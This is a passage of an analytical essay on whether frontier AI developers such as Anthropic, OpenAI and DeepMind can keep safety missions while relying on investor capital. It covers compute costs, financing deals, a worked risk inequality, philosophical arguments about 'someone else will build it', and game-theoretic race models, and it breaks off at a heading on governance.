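# Can an AI safety mission survive on investors' money? Partial success, no success and the evidence so far

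## What outside money buys and what it asks for

Several of the companies that train the most capable AI models began as attempts to make such models less dangerous. Their founders believed that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, through loss of control or misuse, and that someone would build it whether or not they did. A group that believes both things can either leave the work to others, who may worry less about the danger, or build advanced AI itself. Building it costs more than donors have been willing to give, so the group would have to take money from investors who expect a profit.

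Three companies took the first course, and most of the evidence comes from them. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and sold itself to Google in 2014. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations and later took investors, chiefly Microsoft. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, took investors' money from the beginning and filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that when a company's business model conflicts with its values, "either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026).

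A safety mission is a stated aim of reducing the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, ranked above profit. Any organisation can state such an aim, so the statement alone proves little. An organisation has partial success if it gives up some of its safety aims but can still affect how companies build powerful AI. It has no success if it keeps those aims intact and affects nothing. These definitions make partial success the better result automatically, and they leave out the outcome that critics fear most, which is an organisation that affects how companies build AI and makes matters worse, for instance by speeding up its rivals. Telling a good effect from a bad one requires a comparison with what would have happened if the organisation had not existed or had not taken the money, which nobody can observe. Whether the effect is good or bad may also change over the years through mission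 drift, in which the aims of the people who fund the organisation or work in it gradually replace its founding aim, even if everyone acts in good faith.

*Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) gives three reasons for building large models, even though researchers can study safety on small ones for modest sums. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. And if future models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic also admitted that safety research at the frontier can speed up the technology it is meant to make safe, but that too much caution leaves the most careful researchers studying systems that no longer matter.

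So8res (2026), a critic of Anthropic, asks in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because one expects to do it more safely than the competition. So8res claims no confident answer, but argues that whoever takes on that job also takes on a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seemed to require it. On this view, an organisation that stays influential but uses its influence only to stay in business is not a partial success.

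### What frontier work costs

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. Its largest expense is computing power, or compute, which covers specialised chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity to run them. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its running costs. Google-backed DeepMind spent $442 million in total that year. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or 58% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). At that rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of OpenAI's 2017 cloud budget in less than two hours. Most of the increase is recent, as Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

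Some of this money runs models for paying customers, so a laboratory without products would need less, though how much less is hard to say. Estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* put the cost of the most expensive training run to date at under $1 million a decade ago and at hundreds of millions of dollars now. A single rich philanthropist might be able to pay for a run of that size, but a developer also has to pay for the experiments that lead up to it, including the ones that fail. The research group Epoch AI compared three developers, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took a minority of research compute at all three.

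Epoch AI estimates in *The finances of AI* that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to roughly $50 billion of compute spending for 2026.

Staff are the second major expense. In a 2024 breakdown of the cost of developing a frontier model, Epoch AI put hardware at 47–67% of the total, research staff at 29–49% and energy at the small remainder. Those percentages are dated, and spending on compute has since grown much faster than payroll. Still, Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, including $1.1 billion in stock-based pay, according to figures Dina reports. A nonprofit has no shares to offer, so OpenAI's early recruits gave up the stock options that AI researchers could get elsewhere. OpenAI later said it created a for-profit arm partly so that it could offer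 equity.

### Who supplies the money

External capital is money an organisation does not earn itself: gifts, equity, loans, a parent company's budget, or computing power from an investor. Each kind has its own terms.

Gifts come with the lightest terms. Donors get no share of any profit, though they can restrict a grant to one purpose, ask for a seat on the board, or decline to give again. However, gifts are unreliable and hard to raise in large amounts. OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion in 2015, but by 2021 the nonprofit had received only about $133 million.

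Venture investors buy shares in a private company and hope to sell them for much more. They commonly negotiate voting rights, sometimes a board seat, and often a veto over a sale of the company or a new issue of shares. None of these rights lets them order the release of a model, and the price they pay influences the company more. Anthropic announced a $30 billion round in February 2026 that valued it at $380 billion, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*. Anyone who bought at that price makes money only if the company becomes worth a good deal more, and Anthropic faces that expectation in every later decision about caution. In an interview quoted in the article, Amodei called the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values "just incredible" and spoke of trying to keep revenue growing tenfold a year. Executives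 seldom volunteer that their investors' hopes weigh on them, so his admission is some evidence of the pressure. It also flatters him, since he added that Anthropic makes things harder for itself by doing more on safety than others do.

A parent company replaces all these negotiations with a budget. DeepMind does not have to raise funding rounds and has no urgent need for revenue of its own. In exchange, Google can appoint its managers, merge it with other units, set its priorities and decide how many chips it gets. A subsidiary that dislikes its allocation cannot switch to a rival cloud provider. Google does not disclose how it divides its machines among the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products, so Epoch AI could only estimate that DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025 was between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a unit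 of measure).

Cloud and chip suppliers that invest in AI developers stand to earn from both the shares and the machines. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, and OpenAI was to spend a significant part of the largest instalment, $10 billion in 2023, on Microsoft's cloud service. Such investors often hold no votes. Microsoft's early stake in OpenAI carried no votes, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". A supplier's leverage comes from the contract for machines, because it can raise prices, deliver late or serve its own laboratory first. Google supplies chips for Anthropic and owns DeepMind, which competes with Anthropic. A developer can reduce this leverage by buying from several suppliers and avoiding long commitments, but this costs money. Anthropic bought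 $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors, in a passage that Dina quotes, that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year commitments.

Lenders have become important only lately. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) takes apart one arrangement worth $34.5 billion:

1. A company set up for this single deal borrows from investment funds and banks.
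2. It buys racks of Google's AI chips with the money and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom, which profits from the sale of the racks, can take over the lease or arrange for somebody to buy them. It then covers what is still missing on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

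Lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion have no such promise from Broadcom. They charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that difference, because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last. A further $15.2 billion of loans pays for five data centres, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent. In October 2026, Broadcom agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion lease in a larger deal of the same type.

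Lease payments constrain a developer's release decisions, even though the lenders have no vote at Anthropic and the contracts that Epoch AI describes do not cover when a model is ready for release. The payments fall due whether or not the next model goes on sale, so a developer that held one back for a year on safety grounds would owe the same sums with less revenue to meet them. If it defaulted, the chips would go to whoever leased or bought them next, possibly a less careful rival.

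Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to limit the growth of compute in the near term. Anthropic announced the building programme in November 2025, when it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, and lenders committed much of the money in early 2026, before that revenue rose sharply. The conclusion rests on one company's deals and on suppliers willing to guarantee them. If it is right, a safety-minded developer will find it harder to live with what it has promised in return for capital than to raise it. Anthropic reported commitments of more than $895 billion, about $448 billion of it due before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, and acknowledged that meeting them would take "significant" revenue growth. Much of its revenue comes from customers who pay by use and have signed no long-term contract.

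Public shareholders usually come last, and at Anthropic they get little formal power. Ordinary buyers receive one vote per share, while a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The trustees of the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the directors. Public shareholders do get information, the right to sue if it is misleading, and a share price that changes every day. Disclosure brought scrutiny even before the first public sale of shares. When Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its filing, Nolan (2026) reported them under the headline *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, although revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year.

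Having investors as an audience may also change what a company is willing to say. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz thinks the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as normal as possible to investors. Such filings contain a lot of boilerplate and lawyers write them defensively, so the tone is weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions, though better evidence of what it thinks shareholders want to hear.

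### Control and dependence

Formal control is the legal power to make decisions such as electing directors, dismissing a chief executive or vetoing a sale. Dependence is the need for something that another party can withhold. Founders who worry about their mission tend to focus on control because lawyers can draft terms for it, while dependence is harder to remove by contract. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had full authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so. Microsoft had no seat on that board, but it offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

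Employees who take most of their pay in shares, like investors, lose money when caution lowers the share price, whatever they think about catastrophe. At Anthropic they will also have some formal power, because on Mowshowitz's reading of the share structure, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. But employees can also give a company reason to be cautious. Researchers who joined because of a safety mission may leave when they stop believing in it, as roughly half of OpenAI's safety researchers did in 2024, so a company that needs such researchers has a commercial reason to keep them persuaded.

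The more cash a developer has, the less it depends on its funders. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, with cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its huge reported losses are a misleading guide to its cash position. Rubio-Licht attributes a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter largely to computing costs, but compute cost $9.9 billion against revenue of $17 billion, so most of the loss must have another source. Mowshowitz attributes a loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year to an accounting rule that required Anthropic, as its share price rose, to revalue notes that convert into shares. Anthropic could survive a refused funding round, but it could not ignore its funders for long, since $131 billion covers less than a third of what it has promised to spend by the end of 2030.

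A developer in demand has some room to refuse terms, because funders compete with one another. Funders also come to depend on the developer. Broadcom has tens of billions of dollars riding on Anthropic's lease payments, so it can hardly walk away. Some critics therefore go too far when they argue that only a company that maximises profit can stay at the frontier, because suppliers and investors will move their money away from any developer with scruples. But Broadcom still needs Anthropic to keep paying, and Anthropic has to keep selling to do so.

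Organisations that fear an AI catastrophe have settled on three strategies. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic build AI commercially. A few others try to build it without selling products. Safe Superintelligence, which the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start in 2024, took investors' money with a plan to sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence, so it doesn't need customers but does need patient shareholders. The remaining groups test other companies' models, publish research or press governments for rules. Donations can cover most of this work, but they don't guarantee access to unreleased models, which a developer can withdraw if it dislikes a group's findings.

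## When compromise lowers the risk: the argument and the race models

A month after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, its chief executive restated the case for the company's existence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the danger depends on how developers train, test and restrict their models, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A company that builds AI carefully, and gets others to do the same, could therefore leave the total risk lower than if it did not exist.

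Amodei expects Anthropic to influence the industry in several ways. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they may match practices that attract good staff. Published risk analyses also help the public oversee the whole industry. He calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, so evidence from outside Anthropic is needed to show whether rivals copy safety practices.

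Amodei also concedes that while the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, such a company speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy despite many mistakes. He does not think abstaining would work, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### The risk inequality

The argument compares a world with the organisation to a world without it, so it can be written as arithmetic. "Building first" here means being the first to build AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The values in the last column are invented to show how the arithmetic works and are not estimates.

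| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Risk of catastrophe if only others build | 20% |
| d | Risk the organisation adds by making the race faster | 3 points |
| b | Risk it removes when rivals copy its good practice | 1 point |
| r₁ | r + d − b, the risk after it enters if a rival builds first | 22% |
| p | Chance that the organisation builds first | 25% |
| k | Chance that its safety aims survive its funding | varies |
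| c | Risk if it builds first with its aims intact | 10% |

Assume that an organisation that has lost its aims is exactly as risky as its rivals. With probability p × k, the organisation builds first and still has its aims, and the risk is c. In every other case the risk is r₁. Total risk after entry is therefore r₁ − p × k × (r₁ − c), and this is lower than r when

p × k × (r₁ − c) > d − b.

The left-hand side is the good that comes from the organisation's chance of winning the race with its aims intact, and the right-hand side is the net harm it does by joining the race.

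With the invented values, the net harm is 2 points and the gap between r₁ and c is 12 points, so p × k must exceed one sixth for entry to lower total risk. Since p is 25%, the break-even value of k is about 67%. If the aims have a 50% chance of surviving, entry raises total risk from 20% to 20.5%. If they have a 90% chance, entry lowers it to 19.3%. An organisation with the same intentions can therefore raise or lower the risk, in both cases by less than one percentage point.

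Small changes in the other values can decide whether entry lowers the risk, whatever the value of k. If rivals copy nothing, the break-even k rises from 67% to 92%. If the organisation's chance of building first is below one sixth, no value of k is high enough. But if copying removes at least as much risk as the faster race adds, entry does no net harm, even if the organisation is certain to lose its aims. A strong enough Race to the Top could therefore support the whole argument by itself, so it matters a great deal whether it is real.

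The baseline matters just as much, because people who decline to found a company can still work on safety from outside. If that work would have cut the risk by 1 percentage point, from 20% to 19%, entry has to bring total risk below 19% to be worthwhile. The break-even k then rises to 100%, so even an organisation that was sure to keep its aims would only match what its founders could have done from outside.

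Investors' money affects several terms in the inequality. It buys compute and staff, which raises p, and it brings pressures that may lower k. The important quantity is their product, the chance that the organisation builds first and still has its aims. A well-funded organisation with a 25% chance of building first and a 50% chance of drifting from its aims does no better on this measure than a poorer one with a 12.5% chance of building first and no drift. If Amodei is right that leading strengthens the Race to the Top and also accelerates the field, then b and d rise with p too. The worked example changes one variable and holds the others fixed, which is therefore not possible in practice.

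### When half the care gives none of the benefit

The inequality assumes the organisation either keeps its aims or loses them, but partial success usually means keeping some of them. Suppose an organisation whose aims have slipped is still half as good as it meant to be, so that the risk if it builds first is 16%, midway between 10% and 22%. The break-even k then falls from 67% to 33%, so compromise looks much more attractive if the aims that survive it still do some good.

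But this holds only if safety improves by degrees, and it may instead require a minimum level of care. A company whose security can stop amateurs but not a foreign intelligence service may still have its dangerous model stolen. A test that needs a month to expose a model's hidden goals may expose nothing if the company releases the model after two weeks. In cases like these, half the care brings no benefit, and the risk stays at 22%. An organisation whose funders were certain to push it below the minimum would add its 2 points of net harm and bring no safety benefit.

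Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay, distinguishes an absolute threshold from a discrimination threshold. An election has an absolute threshold, so a candidate who needs 1,001 votes gets nothing from 999. Electricity use in a shortage has a discrimination threshold, below which a harm is real but too small to notice. Someone who leaves a heater on may lengthen everybody's power cut by a hundredth of a second, and the harm grows as more people do the same. For harms of this kind, Glover proposes a principle of divisibility. If a hundred such acts together do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it.

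He illustrates the principle with a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. On the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. On the second, the bandits have moral qualms, so each takes only one bean from every bowl. Every bowl holds a hundred beans, so the villagers go just as hungry. No bandit has noticeably harmed any one villager, yet it would be absurd to call the second raid innocent. The added speed d looks like this kind of harm. One more developer may shorten the time available for safety work by an amount too small to detect and still be responsible for its share of the harm.

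At least one formal model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives AI safety an absolute threshold. The threshold represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, and it advances at a steady speed. The risk of disaster is zero while the most capable AI is at or below the threshold. Above it, the risk is positive, may start with a sudden jump, and rises with distance from the threshold. If the jump is large, a leader only slightly above the threshold already runs most of the risk, so its relative caution reduces the danger only a little.

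A minimum level of care weakens the case for compromise less when nobody knows where that minimum is. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere between no care and full care, an organisation that takes half the care has an even chance of meeting it, so the expected benefit is half that of full care. The objection is strongest for people with a specific reason to think the minimum is high.

### "Someone else will build it anyway"

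All versions of the argument assume that r stays high if the organisation stays out. Glover's essay is about people who rely on this assumption. A scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons, agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, and adds, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover notes that a hired killer or an overseer at a Nazi death camp could say the same, since someone will always accept the post. Most people find the excuse repellent, but anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it hard to refute. As Kagan (2011) describes the problem in *Do I Make a Difference?*, consequentialism condemns an act only if the act makes a difference, so it seems unable to condemn any one of many acts that are disastrous together.

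Glover is not persuaded by the usual objection, "what if everyone did that?" He follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a full description of the act must include the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. On that description, asking what would happen if everyone in that position accepted gives the same answer as asking what would happen if one person did. Ignoring other people's behaviour can lead to worse results, since a state might disarm alone and be destroyed.

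Glover looks instead at side effects, and they match the terms of the inequality closely.

- The scientist could have done something useful instead, whereas the person who takes the job in his place probably would not have. This is the outside work that raised the break-even k to 100%.
- Accepting the job makes it more respectable among colleagues who value the scientist's opinion. Refusing it on principle does a little to discredit the field, and leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. An AI company's respectability may likewise draw talent and money into the race, which adds to d.
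- A scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly has to keep up a deception for years, and may find that the dishonesty spreads to the rest of life. He may also come to despise himself, and Glover thinks people need some self-respect to behave morally at all. These are doubts about k, and they arise before any investor makes a demand.

Side effects do not always defeat the excuse. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and no prospect of other work, whose refusal nobody would notice. He contrasts this scientist with someone like Bertrand Russell, whose example could matter a great deal. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were much closer to Russell's position. They were prominent in a small field and could have found other work, so they mostly did not meet the conditions that make the excuse respectable.

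Glover's scientist claims only that he does no harm, whereas Amodei claims that Anthropic does good. If someone else would build the same thing at the same time with the same care, a company's entry would change nothing, so there would be no safety reason for it. Even then, someone who profits might owe something. In *Carbon Leakage and the Argument from No Difference*, Rendall grants for the sake of argument that rich countries' emissions leave the victims of climate change no worse off than they would otherwise be. Rendall argues that these countries still owe compensation because they receive benefits produced at the victims' expense. By the same reasoning, investors in a frontier developer would owe something to the people whose lives it puts at risk, even if a rival would have endangered them equally.

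A further objection is that every group that acts on the excuse makes it truer. Glover calls such effects spirals. For example, as more people abandon a currency, others trust it less, and so still more people abandon it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing works the same way, because an actor that races makes its opponents more likely to race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) If so, earlier builders who acted on the same assumption about r helped make it truer.

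With the invented numbers, a series of sensible decisions can end badly. A first organisation enters with a 90% chance of keeping its aims and expects to lower the risk from 20% to 19.3%. It loses them, which leaves the risk at 22%. Some of its staff leave in dismay and found a second organisation with the same prospects. The second organisation adds another 2 points of net harm, but its chance of winning with its aims intact brings total risk down to about 20.9%. That is lower than 22%, so it was right to enter, but the risk is still higher than the 20% before anybody entered. A third organisation could now make the same calculation.

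According to a summary in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover's essay ends with a related worry. If people generally believed that seemingly harmful acts were permissible whenever they made no difference, they would use specious versions of the argument to excuse terrible things. An organisation that stands to earn billions if it decides to build has an obvious reason to overestimate r and k.

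### A race in which caution loses

The argument depends on why rivals would be careless and how one more competitor would affect them. The best-known answer is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one.

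Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If enmity is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's safe and successful AI as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The added risk matters only if the team wins, which has probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls with more teams and with more enmity between them. It rises with μ, because cutting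 safety gains a team little when natural differences in capability are large.

The table below applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a capability range of μ = 2, and gives the probability of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
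| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The danger rises down the columns with more teams and more enmity, and across the rows with more information. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team knows exactly how far ahead it is and takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a close race is very dangerous. However, more teams can lower the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a crowded field is less likely to have a weak winner. At μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the danger slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

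The result on information depends on the winner-takes-all scoring, in which the slightest lead guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let chance affect who wins. In their model, states compete less when they learn that they are far apart in the race and more when they learn that they are close.

In the 2013 model, a safety-minded company is one more team, and adding a team usually raises the risk. The model assumes that all teams want the same things, so it cannot represent a mission. A team that refused to cut corners would win only if its lead in capability exceeded the amount of safety its rivals had given up. Raising billions for compute is one way to get such a lead. A founder who believes that a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe has high enmity (e), which in the model makes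 a team cut its precautions further. The conviction that the wrong people must not win brings safety-minded groups into the race, and it may also make them careless.

### Later models: who slows down, and why

More recent models let developers divide limited resources between speed and safety. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a larger number of firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed and raises the risk of doom. Above a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. As Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), a firm that stays out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well compete and hope to win. Each firm races because "someone else will", although all of them would be better off if none did.

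The same model gives some support to the argument for compromise. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk of doom if the number of firms is below a critical level, because the money can pay for more safety as well as more speed. Above that level, they raise the risk. A firm that can convincingly commit itself to caution also leads its rivals to slow down, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some conditions. But rivals have less reason to believe an investor-funded company's commitment if shareholders might later undo it.

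*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of extra competitors. In its model, each laboratory decides what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out every laboratory's stake. With three laboratories, each takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed creates but keeps the whole commercial advantage, so it races.

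| Laboratories | Compute spent on capability research | Time to AI that beats top experts | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would race at the assumed speed. He treats 75% as the top of a range and repeats the analysis at 25%. The model's contribution is the changes between rows, since the levels follow from these assumptions and aren't evidence about the real world.

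Those changes bear directly on d. In Gan's model, a given pace carries the same total danger however many laboratories there are, so the rise from 53% to 75% when a third laboratory joins comes entirely from faster racing. That rise is 22 percentage points, compared with 3 in the worked example. If we use 22 points for d in the inequality, keep c at 10%, and assume that rivals copy nothing and the entrant has a one-in-three chance of building first, the break-even k is just over 100%, so even an incorruptible third laboratory would raise the risk. This calculation is rough, because in Gan's model each laboratory is a source of danger whether or not it wins, and the newcomer is as commercial as the rest. But it does show that assuming 3 points favoured the entrant.

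Gan is also less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about leading by example. If one laboratory adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry benefits much less than it would from a common rule. If a laboratory slows only slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is relative to what every survivor keeps. With Gan's baseline values, the two effects cancel exactly and rivals keep their pace. Laboratories also partly offset extra safety work. When every laboratory in the model must spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, they all put the rest into capability research and leave nothing for customers. The risk falls from 75% to 53.6%, a smaller drop than if they had kept to their old pace.

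A model published two months earlier leads to a different conclusion. Fudenberg and Koh study two profit-maximising firms that can see each other's progress and can pause, race or move at any speed in between, changing speed at any moment. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms have no mission, and their only reason to avoid disaster is the loss of future profits.

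The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to outrun the safety threshold. When the hazard is low, the only equilibrium of the type studied, in which firms respond to the current state of the race, is full-speed racing. At intermediate levels, firms may either race or pace (slow down so that safety work can keep up), depending on what each expects of the other. When the hazard is high, only pacing is an equilibrium. A simple comparison explains part of this. Suppose that racing instead of pacing would make both firms' profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster. Joint pacing is then worth more to them than joint racing once the danger of racing is equivalent to a constant chance of disaster above 5% a year. For pacing to last, each firm must also resist the temptation to pull ahead, which grows when firms can hide their progress. If a new capability becomes visible only after a lag, a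 firm can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

The disagreement is partly about whether a developer can reduce the danger it faces by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it can, because the hazard depends on how capable the most advanced AI is, and the leader keeps that level from rising when it pauses. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe falls on everyone no matter who causes it, so it cancels out of each actor's decision about when to move, and nobody holds back however terrible it would be. Gan's model falls between these two, because each laboratory takes into account only a fraction of the danger it creates.

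Which model is closer to the truth matters a great deal to a safety-minded founder. If ordinary profit-seekers would restrain themselves once the danger became large and obvious, r is lower than the founder fears, and a new competitor would do less good. It could even do harm, though Fudenberg and Koh's game has only two firms and cannot show how a third would affect their restraint. If the prospect of a shared catastrophe gives nobody a reason to slow down, r is high and a careful winner would be valuable, but a careful organisation's good example will not influence anyone.

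Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that first-mover advantages can make competing firms release AI too early, but that firms may instead wait for rivals to run the experiments, so that too few enter. In the second case, an extra developer willing to experiment would benefit the others. That case seems a poor description of the frontier in 2026, where several companies are spending tens of billions of dollars to be early.

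### People and language models in the race

Models assume that players reason well and want the same things. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. Each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

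The experimenters' main preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and players' general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The rival's behavior did predict them in an analysis the experimenters added afterwards. In its fullest version, a rival's Unsafe choice in one round nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made players safer if both had just played Safe, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions.

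To explain the pattern, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which strategies that earn more become more common. With strong selection, always playing Unsafe does best when the private risk is low. At intermediate risk, the best strategy is to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival. At high risk, it is to open with Safe and then copy. A Race to the Top needs conditional players like these, because a safe opening by one side then keeps both sides safe. But they are equally suited to a race to the bottom, and the experiment gives no reason to expect one more than the other. The experiment also leaves out the central feature of the real problem, which is that one player's risk-taking can ruin others. In the experiment, the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk.

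*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the same game to leading language models and extends it to more than two companies. It found that the models settled on extreme policies, whereas people's choices had varied more. This is useful to know if AI agents are going to make such decisions, but it is poor evidence about how a board of directors behaves when investors are waiting for a release.

One recent simulation does include investors, but it doesn't test whether they erode a safety mission. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) models six AI developers, a regulator, the media, 51 groups of customers and four kinds of funder: venture capital, corporate investors, governments and foundations. In each of 40 rounds, developers divide their budgets between capability research, safety and product work, and funders distribute money according to benchmark scores, adoption,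 press coverage and past incidents. Dave and colleagues use the simulation to study whether benchmark designers should keep the contents secret, comparing how well scores on public and private benchmarks match users' satisfaction. They describe it as a way to generate hypotheses, not predictions. The design is close to what a test of mission drift would need. Someone could replace venture capital with foundation money and see how safety budgets changed, although the answer would depend heavily on how the programmers had programmed each funder to behave.

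### Quantities that no model supplies

The race models are most informative about d. In most of them, an additional competitor makes a race faster or less safe, but they differ on the size of the effect and on the exceptions. For the other terms they provide assumptions at best. The baseline risk r is an input, and Gan's own range for it is 25% to 75%. No model estimates the gap between r₁ and c, which is how much safer a careful winner would be than a careless one, or shows whether care has a threshold. None estimates b for real companies, or what the founders would have achieved by working outside a developer.

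The largest gap in these models is k, the chance that the organisation keeps its mission. In Armstrong and colleagues' model a team's values never change, and Gan fixes safety effort at 5% of compute. Fudenberg and Koh's firms want profit from the start, so they have no mission to lose. None of the three models includes an investor who could press for an earlier release, a trustee who could refuse, or an employee with shares. Yet in the worked example, changing k from 50% to 90% changed whether the organisation should have existed. Any estimate of k has to come from what the legal documents allow and what companies did when caution cost them money.

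## What charters, trusts and share rights can enforce

When the people who run a company disagree, its legal documents determine who can dismiss whom, who can go to court and who can rewrite the rules. These documents are useful evidence about k, the chance that an organisation's safety aims survive its funding, because they indicate who would win a fight if everyone used every power they had, though not whether anyone would start one.

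In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) define "guardians" as people who can override a company's investors for the sake of a mission and answer only to themselves. They know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with the investors' interests: the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three cases are too few for a track record, so the exact terms of each arrangement matter a great deal.

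### Nonprofit control and the capped profit

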